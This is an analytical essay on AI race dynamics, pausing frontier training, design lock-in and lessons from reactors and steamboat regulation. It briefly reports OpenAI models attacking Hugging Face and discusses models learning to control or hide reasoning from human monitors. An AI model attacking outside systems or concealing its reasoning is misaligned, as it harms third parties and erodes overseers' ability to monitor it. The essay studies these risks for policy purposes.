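On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a decision that seems to contradict the race models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial when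 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next.

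AI would still progress during six weeks without pretraining, because research continues. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of such a pause in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives.

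| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI does all AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
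| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low and describes the estimates for waiting periods as very uncertain. The two sets of estimates also share a model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. But the comparison between the measures makes sense, because Anthropic delays pretraining once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model, including those that would have sped up the research most. Gould and Bostock point out that during a waiting period researchers can still work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

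These estimates are of the benefit to society, not the cost to Anthropic. The company could lose six weeks of sales of its next model while delaying dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If so, the decision was expensive for Anthropic, as the race models imply, and did little for safety except through what the company does with the time. But the cost may have been lower. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that moving so many researchers to safety work was costly in any case.

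### Why would the leader slow down?

The simplest explanation for the delay that is consistent with a race is that Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, that the company asking everyone to slow down was the one winning. A leader can give up some speed and stay in front, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve its lead. This explanation also fits the condition in Anthropic's policy and the experiment's tentative finding about players who were ahead. Being ahead does not make the concern insincere, but the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were six months behind.

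The company could also afford to wait, having raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares jumped on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), rising about 8% in early trading according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, which cites Reuters. If developers competed only on speed, the news should have lowered the price. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, as in Tsoy's account. They may instead have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, or expected the laws Amodei was proposing to hold rivals back, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

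Some of the work also protects Anthropic itself. If a competitor stole the model, Anthropic would lose what it had spent on training, so even a selfish company would invest in better security. The pause in general releases is harder to explain by self-interest, since many victims of misuse have no connection to the company.

Amodei's explanation is that safety can attract employees as well as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company. If he is right, skilled researchers' choice of employer also puts pressure on developers to adopt safer practices,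 an effect that neither the race game nor Tsoy's model includes. The evidence is his own account, though, and a rival could respond by offering higher pay instead of adopting the practice. Amodei accepts that commercial competition produces a race to the bottom at the same time.

### Agreeing on a limit

If each company is careful only while the others are, they might do better by agreeing to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position in those terms in July. OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face, and Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Several OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a slower pace. One of them, Leo Gao, argued that survival depended on companies coordinating to slow down.

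Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns at Anthropic were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so its rivals have little reason to follow.

OpenAI offered its own plan on the day Amodei published his second essay, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses both. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure, which came from Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient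 because a developer can calculate it from the model's predictions alone, before seeing what the finished product can do.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error after pretraining. This is a familiar problem with selection by a score. If an agreement limits one way of improving models, companies compete by using the ways it leaves open.

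A limit might help keep models' visible reasoning readable, because silent reasoning improves as perplexity falls. But a shift to training by trial and error could teach models to control what that visible reasoning reveals.

Even with a better measure, companies would still be unsure whether their rivals were respecting the limit. Players in the race game could respond to a rival's unsafe move because they saw it on the screen. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with nearly the same access as an employee, and report incidents and broken commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. A shared limit on speed, however, requires rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

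## How an early lead can fix a design in place

A slower pace would also give companies longer to compare designs before the industry settles on one. After that, a safer alternative may struggle to sell even if it works well, because customers, suppliers and engineers will have fitted their work around the existing design.

### How an industry settles on a design

Makers of a new product usually disagree about what form it should take. In 1978, William Abernathy and James Utterback described how that disagreement tends to end. Utterback explains in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that an industry starts in a "fluid" phase. The product is crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something a few customers badly want. Makers change it often, and nobody can say exactly which qualities matter most. As people gain experience with it, one form starts to outsell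 the rest and becomes the dominant design. Examples include the sealed cooling unit in home refrigerators and the standardised diesel locomotive.

After that, firms compete mainly on price. They buy specialised machinery and tie suppliers to the design, until even a small change to the product means changing the factory too. Some competitors drop out, and the rest make small improvements. A safety feature that fits the dominant design can still spread quickly, but one that needs a different design requires firms to replace all of this investment. Utterback adds that as a product matures, makers become less likely to make performance improvements that customers cannot easily evaluate and compare. These include many safety improvements.

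AI agents in 2026 still resemble a product in the fluid phase, since companies change the agents' permissions and checks every few months. But agents already show some of the signs that George White, whom Utterback cites, thought could identify a dominant design early. In White's view, such a design removes a basic limit on the product, makes improvements to its other parts more valuable, and opens new markets. An agent isn't limited by its user's time, gains from every improvement in the underlying model, and can take on work that nobody would have supervised step by step. White also expected a dominant design to build on existing operations instead of replacing them, and tools fit that description better than agents do.

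### Arthur's model of an early lead

Abernathy and Utterback describe what happens once a design wins, but not why that design won. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall speculated that if competing firms all gained from growth, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", as W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute recounts. Arthur's 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how small accidents could decide who gets that start.

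His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a design more attractive to the next buyer. This can happen because makers learn from experience, or because users benefit from making the same choice as others. A railway, for example, gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to.

To put the model in terms of AI, suppose firms choose between an agent and a workflow. Half are in a hurry and naturally prefer agents, and the other half are cautious and prefer workflows. They arrive one at a time in random order. Each buys and keeps whichever product is worth more to it at that moment, choosing its natural favourite if there is a tie.

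| Buyer | Value of an agent | Value of a workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried firm | 20 + agents sold so far | 10 + workflows sold so far |
| Cautious firm | 10 + agents sold so far | 20 + workflows sold so far |

At first, every firm buys its favourite. But if agents get 11 sales ahead, they become worth more than workflows even to a cautious firm, because the lead outweighs its preference of 10 for workflows. From then on, every firm buys an agent and the lead keeps growing. Workflows win in the same way if they get 11 ahead.

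Let P(d) be the chance that agents take the market when they are d sales ahead. The next buyer is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one:

P(d) = ½ × P(d + 1) + ½ × P(d − 1)

Since P(11) is 1 and P(−11) is 0, the solution is

P(d) = (d + 11) / 22

From an even start, agents win half the time, and the market takes 121 sales on average to settle. With a head start of five sales, agents win about 73% of the time. Even someone who knew every firm's preferences could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which the firms would arrive.

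A small head start matters much less when most buyers lean the same way. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, gives a formula for this case. If p is the share of hurried firms and q is the share of cautious ones, then

P(d) = (1 − (q/p)^(d + 11)) / (1 − (q/p)^22)

| Hurried firms | Starting position | Chance that agents take the market |
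|---|---|---|
| 50% | Even | 50% |
| 50% | Agents 5 ahead | 73% |
| 55% | Even | 90% |
| 55% | Workflows 5 ahead | 71% |

If Gwern is right that buyers systematically prefer agents, agents would probably have won without a lucky start. An early lead decides the outcome mainly when buyers' preferences are split fairly evenly between designs, or when the lead is large before most customers arrive.

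### When the market settles on the worse design

In this example neither design is better overall, so lock-in does no obvious damage. Hurried firms are happier if agents win, while cautious firms are happier if workflows win. But lock-in can cause a clear loss when designs improve at different rates.

Suppose that all firms have the same preferences. Design A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while design B is worth only 5 at first but gains 2 with each sale. The first firm buys A, which makes A more attractive to the second firm, and every later firm buys A for the same reason. Each firm makes the best choice available at the time, but after 20 sales A is worth 30, whereas B would have been worth 45 if those firms had bought it instead.

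The cost of correcting the mistake grows with every sale. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 would have been enough to get the first firm to buy B. After 20 sales, it would take more than 25, because B is still worth only 5. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little once a market has settled.

Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner, though. If sales could never add more than 8 to a product's value in the first example, a cautious firm would always prefer a workflow, and the two designs would share the market. Buyers with different needs can also keep two designs in use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market into the 1920s. One was more efficient, but the other could spin a wider range of cotton. Workflows might remain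 in use in a similar way in insurance or medicine, where the correct order of steps rarely changes.

### The reactor that began in a submarine

Cowan (1990) applied this theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. When an atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. Most reactors use a moderator to slow the neutrons down and a coolant to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their main rivals were gas-graphite reactors, which use graphite as the moderator and a gas as the coolant, and heavy-water reactors, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Most power reactors today use light water, but many specialists thought it inferior to the alternatives.

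Light-water reactors got their start because the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay submerged without air for their engines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, strongly favoured light water. John Lindberg writes in NEI Magazine that the Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf, but that it proved less reliable.

The naval work then shaped the first American civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear research, wanted to do more of it before building the station, but lost the argument. By the end of 1960 the Navy's programme had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, the Navy's main reactor suppliers, had completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

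American power companies placed their first wave of commercial orders, for 13 nuclear stations, only between 1962 and 1965. By then light water reactors had a large head start, and Cowan concludes that they were entrenched before the other technologies were ready to enter the market.

Westinghouse and General Electric then made light water hard to refuse by offering fixed-price contracts, under which they would bear any unforeseen construction costs. For the Oyster Creek station in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 estimate. In Europe, American subsidies applied only to reactor types already tested in the United States. When Europeans set aside their own gas-graphite designs, American power companies took it as another sign that light water was the right choice.

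Much of this confidence went beyond what experience supported. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926. Experience did lower costs, and Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%. A saving of about 16% could help a design beat a slightly better rival, but probably not a much better one, so expectations and government support must have contributed a good deal to the light-water reactor's success.

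The military, rather than customers, gave light-water reactors their head start, but competing designs had military backing too. Lindberg points out that gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Anyone who had predicted the winner by counting the earliest plants would therefore have been wrong. Light water, however, had the support of the richest government and of two large manufacturers willing to take on their customers' risk.

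### Was light water the worse design?

The case for the rival designs was partly about safety. In a gas-graphite reactor, the coolant cannot boil away, and the large mass of graphite absorbs heat, so the core warms slowly if cooling fails. A typical heavy-water reactor sends its coolant through many separate tubes instead of one large pressure vessel, so a single break affects less of the core. The tubes also sit in a tank of cooler heavy water that can absorb some heat. A light-water reactor produces more power in a smaller space, which is useful in a submarine but leaves less time to act in an emergency.

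These features don't prove that the rivals would have caused fewer accidents. Hot graphite can burn in air, for example, and in a typical heavy-water reactor, losing coolant speeds up the reaction for a short time. A fair comparison would be possible only if engineers had spent decades finding and fixing the faults of hundreds of gas-graphite reactors.

Cowan himself cautions that nobody can prove light water inferior, because he defines the superior technology as the one that would have produced the greatest net benefit if it had survived, and we can observe only the one that did. The evidence is mixed. Heavy-water reactors had performed better on average by 1987, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s, but those averages ignore differences in regulation between countries. In 1954, cost studies put one kind of light-water reactor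 at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 0.65 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 1.03. Theodore Stern, who summarised the studies, warned that even the largest of these differences might be within the margin of uncertainty.

The reactor case is therefore good evidence that early backing can decide which design wins, but weaker evidence that the more dangerous design won.

### Is costly lock-in rare?

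The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that markets seldom get stuck with a clearly inferior design. They began with the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found serious flaws in the wartime US Navy trial behind many such claims, and evidence that August Dvorak, the rival keyboard's inventor, had been involved in it. They also cited a 1956 government study in which typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard gained no advantage over typists given more practice on QWERTY.

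Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a much better design gives someone an opportunity to make money. Its owner can sell it at a loss until enough people have adopted it, rent it to customers nervous about committing, or pay customers' switching costs. Arthur's model leaves this out because it assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies or can set their price. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people sometimes regret an early choice, but they count it as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option at the time and could have adopted it for less than it was worth.

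Defenders of the lock-in theory, including Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY story famous, replied that this test excludes most of the important cases. People often learn which design is better only by using the designs, and by then it may be too expensive to switch. The loss is real even if nobody could have avoided it profitably, and it may be worth paying to keep several designs in use until people know more. Switching can also require coordination, since a railway that changes its track gauge alone cuts itself off from its neighbours.

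The reactor case supports parts of both arguments. General Electric and Westinghouse took on their customers' risk to win early sales, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a promising design to do. But this tactic works for whichever design has the richest backer, whether or not that design is the best.

The objection is also much weaker when the benefits of a better design go to outsiders. If a new keyboard made typists 35% faster, their employers would gain and could pay for it. If a new kind of AI system halved the harm to people who never bought it, its maker could not charge those people, so the chance to profit that Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on might not exist. Their argument gives good reason to expect markets to abandon agents that keep losing their owners money, but little reason to expect this when the agents harm other people instead.

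### The chips that favour one kind of model

In AI too, a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is the best idea. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery". Researchers had most of the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them badly. The networks multiply large grids of numbers, which takes many simple calculations that can run at once, while ordinary processors were built to carry out varied instructions one after another. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games and films, solved this problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two such cores and four GPUs.

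Neural networks, which once lost this lottery, have since won it. Chipmakers now design chips around the operations that today's networks use most, which makes unusual designs slower by comparison. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from different angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. A chipmaker needs demand for a chip to last for years, so it has little reason to design one for an idea that nobody has yet sold.

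The dominant design today is the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a Transformer is mathematically a graph neural network in which every item connects to every other. Graph networks with fewer connections are orders of magnitude slower to train on current chips, despite having fewer connections to compute, because the chips are built for dense grids of numbers. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPUs made the Transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". Seol may be right, but the argument rests largely on the variety of structures in the brain, and a network modelled on that variety would still have to outperform Transformers.

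Growing sales could strengthen the Transformer's position. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flexible GPUs are still the default for training the most advanced models, but custom chips from companies such as Google and Amazon have become the default for running established models in large volumes. It lists inflexibility and lock-in among the custom chips' drawbacks. But dependence on a single chip supplier might weaken. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) finds that four manufacturers' chips have converged on similar basic operations over 15 years. In some of its tests, a program not written for any particular manufacturer's chip ran faster than one written for a specific manufacturer's chip. If chips become interchangeable because they all do the same few things well, customers can change supplier easily, but there will still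 be no chip that runs a different kind of model fast.

Locking in a design could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Transformers have often had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets people read it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for Transformers could marginalise alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly. If much of that refining never appeared as readable text, being locked in to Transformers would help people to monitor AI. But chips don't keep reasoning readable for long, because they can also run designs that hide some of it. Recurrent depth, the technique OpenAI used in GPT-6 Astra, repeats layers that existing chips already run well, so the model can do some of its reasoning without writing it out.

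Chips also give agents little advantage over tools, because a chip performs the same calculations whether the model's answer appears on a screen or triggers a payment. Any lock-in to agents has to come from something other than chips.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether researchers were already concentrating on fewer ideas. They identified the AI papers in an online archive of 1.84 million research papers, used software to sort their contents into 557 topics, and calculated how varied the research was each year. On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how popular each topic is, levelled off earlier.

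Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers that had company authors with samples of the same size that had none. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies worked more on language, computer vision and computing hardware, and less on health applications, ethics and methods other than deep learning. One would expect this if commercial research concentrates on whatever will sell soonest.

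The difference is less clear for individual organisations. When Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers each organisation published, companies' research was narrower in most versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only 5 of 18. The organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as well as Google and Microsoft. Universities whose researchers want to work at the frontier may follow the same research trends as companies.

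The data also end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They measure the variety of topics rather than designs, and topics could become more varied as people used Transformers for medicine, law and robotics, even if they gave up on every other kind of network. And the variety of topics levelled off rather than fell, so the study provides only weak evidence of lock-in.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that shared software and benchmarks have given today's language models a momentum that restricts the search for alternatives. It also argues that small errors build up as these models write, making them brittle on long tasks. Yet agents built on these models can now finish work that would take a person a week. A dominant design can keep improving past the point where its critics expected it to fail, which is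 one reason it is hard to tell whether a design dominates because of lock-in or because it works well.

### What could lock in agents

Programming may play the role for AI agents that submarines played for light-water reactors. The reactors suited submarines, which needed a compact source of power, and manufacturers then sold them for use on land, where there was plenty of room. Developers similarly refined agents on code, where automatic tests catch many mistakes and programmers can often reverse the rest, and now sell them for other work, where mistakes may be harder to catch or reverse. AI companies also want agents for their own research, so, like the Navy, they would support the design even if ordinary customers did not ask for it.

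Training reinforces this lead. Developers who train agents by trial and error need simulated workplaces, called training environments, where the model can act and a program can score the result. A simulated billing system, for example, can check thousands of times a day whether the model has corrected an invoice. It cannot easily check whether the model gave a clerk good advice, because that depends on what the clerk understood and did. Money spent on environments therefore improves agents more than it improves tools, and better agents bring in money for more environments.

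Benchmarks may have a similar effect. Many of the tests companies use to compare their newest models, such as Terminal-Bench, score tasks that an agent completes alone. A tool that helped an accountant catch twice as many errors would get no credit for this on such a test. Utterback's observation applies here because developers will favour improvements that customers can compare.

The third source of lock-in is the customer's own software. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes how companies that develop software with agents turn their specifications, tests and internal guidelines into instructions that agents can follow. She expects this to create new path dependencies, in which earlier choices restrict later ones. A company also has to connect an agent to its email, databases and payment systems before the agent can do much. Most of this work stays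 useful if the company switches to a better agent from another vendor, but much of it would be wasted if the company went back to having people carry out each action.

These mechanisms are all plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much they matter. Researchers could follow companies that bought agents early and record what it would cost them to return to tools or workflows.

### Changing the model and changing the design

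Customers can change models quite easily, as DoorDash's use of 25 families of Chinese models suggests. Moving to a new model may take weeks of testing, whereas replacing a power station's reactor would mean building a new one. This limits how long any one AI company can keep its customers, but those customers might not be able to stop using agents as easily.

Suppose an insurer lets an agent settle small claims and no longer employs the 12 people who used to approve them. In this invented example, testing a new model for the agent costs $20,000. Going back to a tool that only proposes settlements would require recruiting and training 12 people at $15,000 each, or $180,000. If either change would save the insurer $50,000 a year after wages, the new model would pay for itself in about five months and the tool in more than three and a half years. An insurer that expected a better agent next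 year would probably wait for it, even if the tool was the better product today.

However, agents and tools often run on the same model, which should make lock-in weaker than it was for reactors. In the earlier example, each sale improved only the design that the firm bought. Suppose instead that each sale also adds 0.8 to the value of the other design, because much of the money goes into a model that both share. A cautious firm then switches to agents only if

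0.2 × (agents sold − workflows sold) > 10

Agents now need a lead of 51 sales to take the market, up from 11. From an even start, the market takes an average of about 2,600 sales to settle, up from 121. Developers and regulators would have much longer to notice a problem and change course.

The software itself is also easy to change. A Claude Code user can turn approval requests back on in the settings, and a company can take away an agent's access to its payment system in an afternoon. It is harder to find people with the time and skill to do the checking. Like Gwern's drivers who forget how to find their own way, staff who have not settled a claim for three years may no longer recognise a bad settlement. A company that keeps some people handling cases themselves pays more, but it can return to closer supervision much faster if its agents start to fail.

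## How accidents, insurance and law act on a design already in use

A design that most customers have adopted can still become safer if someone has to pay when it fails. American river steamboats are a well-documented example. By the late 1830s, nearly every boat on the Mississippi and its tributaries had a high-pressure steam engine, and boilers exploded several times a year. Boatbuilders, engineers and Congress eventually made explosions much rarer by adding parts to the high-pressure engine and setting tests and rules for it, rather than by going back to the low-pressure engine it had replaced.

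### Was the winning engine more dangerous?

A low-pressure engine gets most of its force from a vacuum, which it creates by cooling steam back into water in a condenser. A high-pressure engine pushes the piston with the steam itself and then releases it into the air, so it needs no condenser and can use a much smaller cylinder. According to *High-Pressure, Part I*, a history of the western steamboat, a high-pressure engine of 24 horsepower weighed half a ton, a quarter as much as a low-pressure engine of the same power, and cost about half as much to build. It burned somewhat more fuel, but wood was plentiful along the rivers, while money and skilled mechanics were scarce.

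Scientific American's *Low Pressure Engines on the Western Waters* reported in 1853 that builders had tried low-pressure boats on the Mississippi and abandoned them because they soon worked badly in muddy water. Their weight was also a problem when the rivers ran low. The magazine still blamed high pressure for the country's explosions, and predicted that explosions would fall in exact proportion to any switch to low-pressure boats.

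Others were less sure that high-pressure boilers were more dangerous. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce called the question unsettled, though it said high-pressure boilers usually killed more people when they failed. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, also doubt that high pressure was the greater danger. They point out that before 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. But that count doesn't allow for how many people travelled on each kind of boat.

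A rough comparison suggests the opposite. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western waters over about three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country. By the Senate committee's figures, the western rivers had 55% of the nation's steamboat tonnage in 1839. If that share was typical, western boats exploded about 3.4 times as often per ton. High pressure may not have been the only reason. Western boats had several boilers side by side, and when passengers crowded to one side at a landing, water drained out of the raised boilers and left hot metal bare. Western engineers were also often poorly trained. Whatever the cause, the design was probably more dangerous as people used it.

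### Safer miles and more deaths

Langlois and colleagues combined a new list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.002 in 1860, a drop of about 97%. Over the same period, travel grew from 50 million person-miles a year to nearly 2.8 billion. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives four explosions in 1825 and six in 1860. Yearly deaths rose from about 30 to about 111.

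Single years are erratic, so the averages below, calculated from the same data, are a better guide.

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.038 | 3 | 18 |
| 1834–38 | 0.023 | 11 | 127 |
| 1839–43 | 0.010 | 8 | 63 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 14 | 180 |
| 1853–57 | 0.002 | 6 | 46 |
| 1858–60 | 0.002 | 6 | 115 |

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke described an unregulated steamboat industry whose disasters forced a reluctant country to accept federal control. Langlois and colleagues reply that the industry was making travel safer per mile long before any effective law. The table is consistent with both accounts. By 1848–52 a mile of travel was almost five times less likely to involve an explosion than in the late 1820s, but ten times as many people were dying each year. Owners' existing incentives, such as the cost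 of a lost boat, made each trip safer but didn't stop total harm from growing. Total harm from AI agents could also grow, even as errors per task become rarer, if people give them far more tasks.

### Why the second law worked better than the first

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed more than 100 people. It passed a much stricter one in 1852. Langlois and colleagues estimated each law's effect, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They found no significant effect from the 1838 law. One version of their analysis implies that the 1852 law cut explosions per mile by about 65%.

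The finding about the 1838 law is the weaker of the two. Explosions per mile fell by more than half in the five years after it passed, and Langlois and colleagues do not print the calculation that led them to dismiss this decline. But deaths would probably have fallen anyway, because Congress acted in an exceptionally bad year, when explosions killed at least 280 people, about twice as many as the year before.

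To test the result for 1852, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the law had passed in other years. Earlier dates produced no significant effect, and later ones produced a weaker effect than 1852. Their figures imply that about 131 explosions would have happened between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the 47 that did. New equipment accounts for some of the drop. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years just before 1852, many owners fitted a separate "doctor" pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped.

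The two laws differed mainly in who checked the boats and when. Under the 1838 law, an owner paid an inspector $5 to certify the boilers and could choose a lenient one. The Senate committee heard of inspectors who issued certificates without going aboard. The law did not require them to test a boiler under pressure, which was the only way to find hidden weaknesses. It relied on punishment after accidents, and made an explosion evidence of negligence in itself. Mashaw (2008), a legal historian, reports only 18 federal prosecutions in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and in six of those the authorities later cancelled all or part of the penalty. Victims seldom sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

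The 1852 law put inspectors on salaries and let them license engineers and order repairs. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. At the owners' request, Congress also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The law therefore succeeded while relying less on liability than the earlier one, which had failed. Mashaw notes that owners of exempt boats began asking for inspections, which suggests that many of them valued the checks.

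Regulators could still choose the wrong remedy. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a device that used a metal with a low melting point to warn of an overheating boiler. The Treasury had installed it on hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently worked poorly. Engineers resented losing control of their machinery and resisted the device until the government abandoned it in the early 1860s.

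### How boiler insurers made inspection pay

At first, insurance did little to protect steamboat passengers. The Senate committee complained that it reduced the owners' risk "without abating that of the public". By 1842, according to Mashaw, insurers had stopped covering steamboat losses from boiler explosions. When an insurer cannot tell good boilers from bad ones, its simple options are to charge everyone a high price or refuse coverage, neither of which makes boilers safer.

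Factory boilers led to a better arrangement, in which the company that inspected a boiler also insured it. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester set up an association to inspect boilers, and in 1859 another English company added insurance to the inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866 and now known as HSB, brought the idea to the United States. Its founders thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and guarantee that the inspector did it properly, since a careless inspection would cost the company money.

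Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the company's fiftieth anniversary, shows how inspection could pay for itself. In the early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid about $40 a year. Roughly half of all premiums was spent on inspection, or $20 for this plant. Inspection was worth that if it reduced the chance of a total loss by at least 0.5 percentage points a year, since 0.5% of $4,000 is $20. Fitch reports that claims fell as a share of premiums when companies inspected thoroughly, and warns that cutting spending on inspection could raise claims by much more than it saved. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and considered 22,077 of them dangerous.

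Insurers counted only the losses their policies covered. Early policies paid for the boiler, the machinery and the building, so a worker's death cost the insurer nothing. Later, states passed laws that made employers pay for injuries and deaths, and policies expanded to cover those claims. Inspections that saved lives then saved insurers money too. The law decided whose losses counted, and insurance gave a company with engineers and records a reason to prevent them.

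Railway locomotive boilers, by contrast, were mostly uninsured, and they exploded unusually often. Fitch reports that these explosions had become noticeably less common in the year or two before he wrote, after a federal commission began to control how railways built and inspected their boilers.

### Driverless taxis

Regulators can act much faster when a product needs a permit. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying, among other things, that the company had not at first shown the department video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and changed the software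 in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

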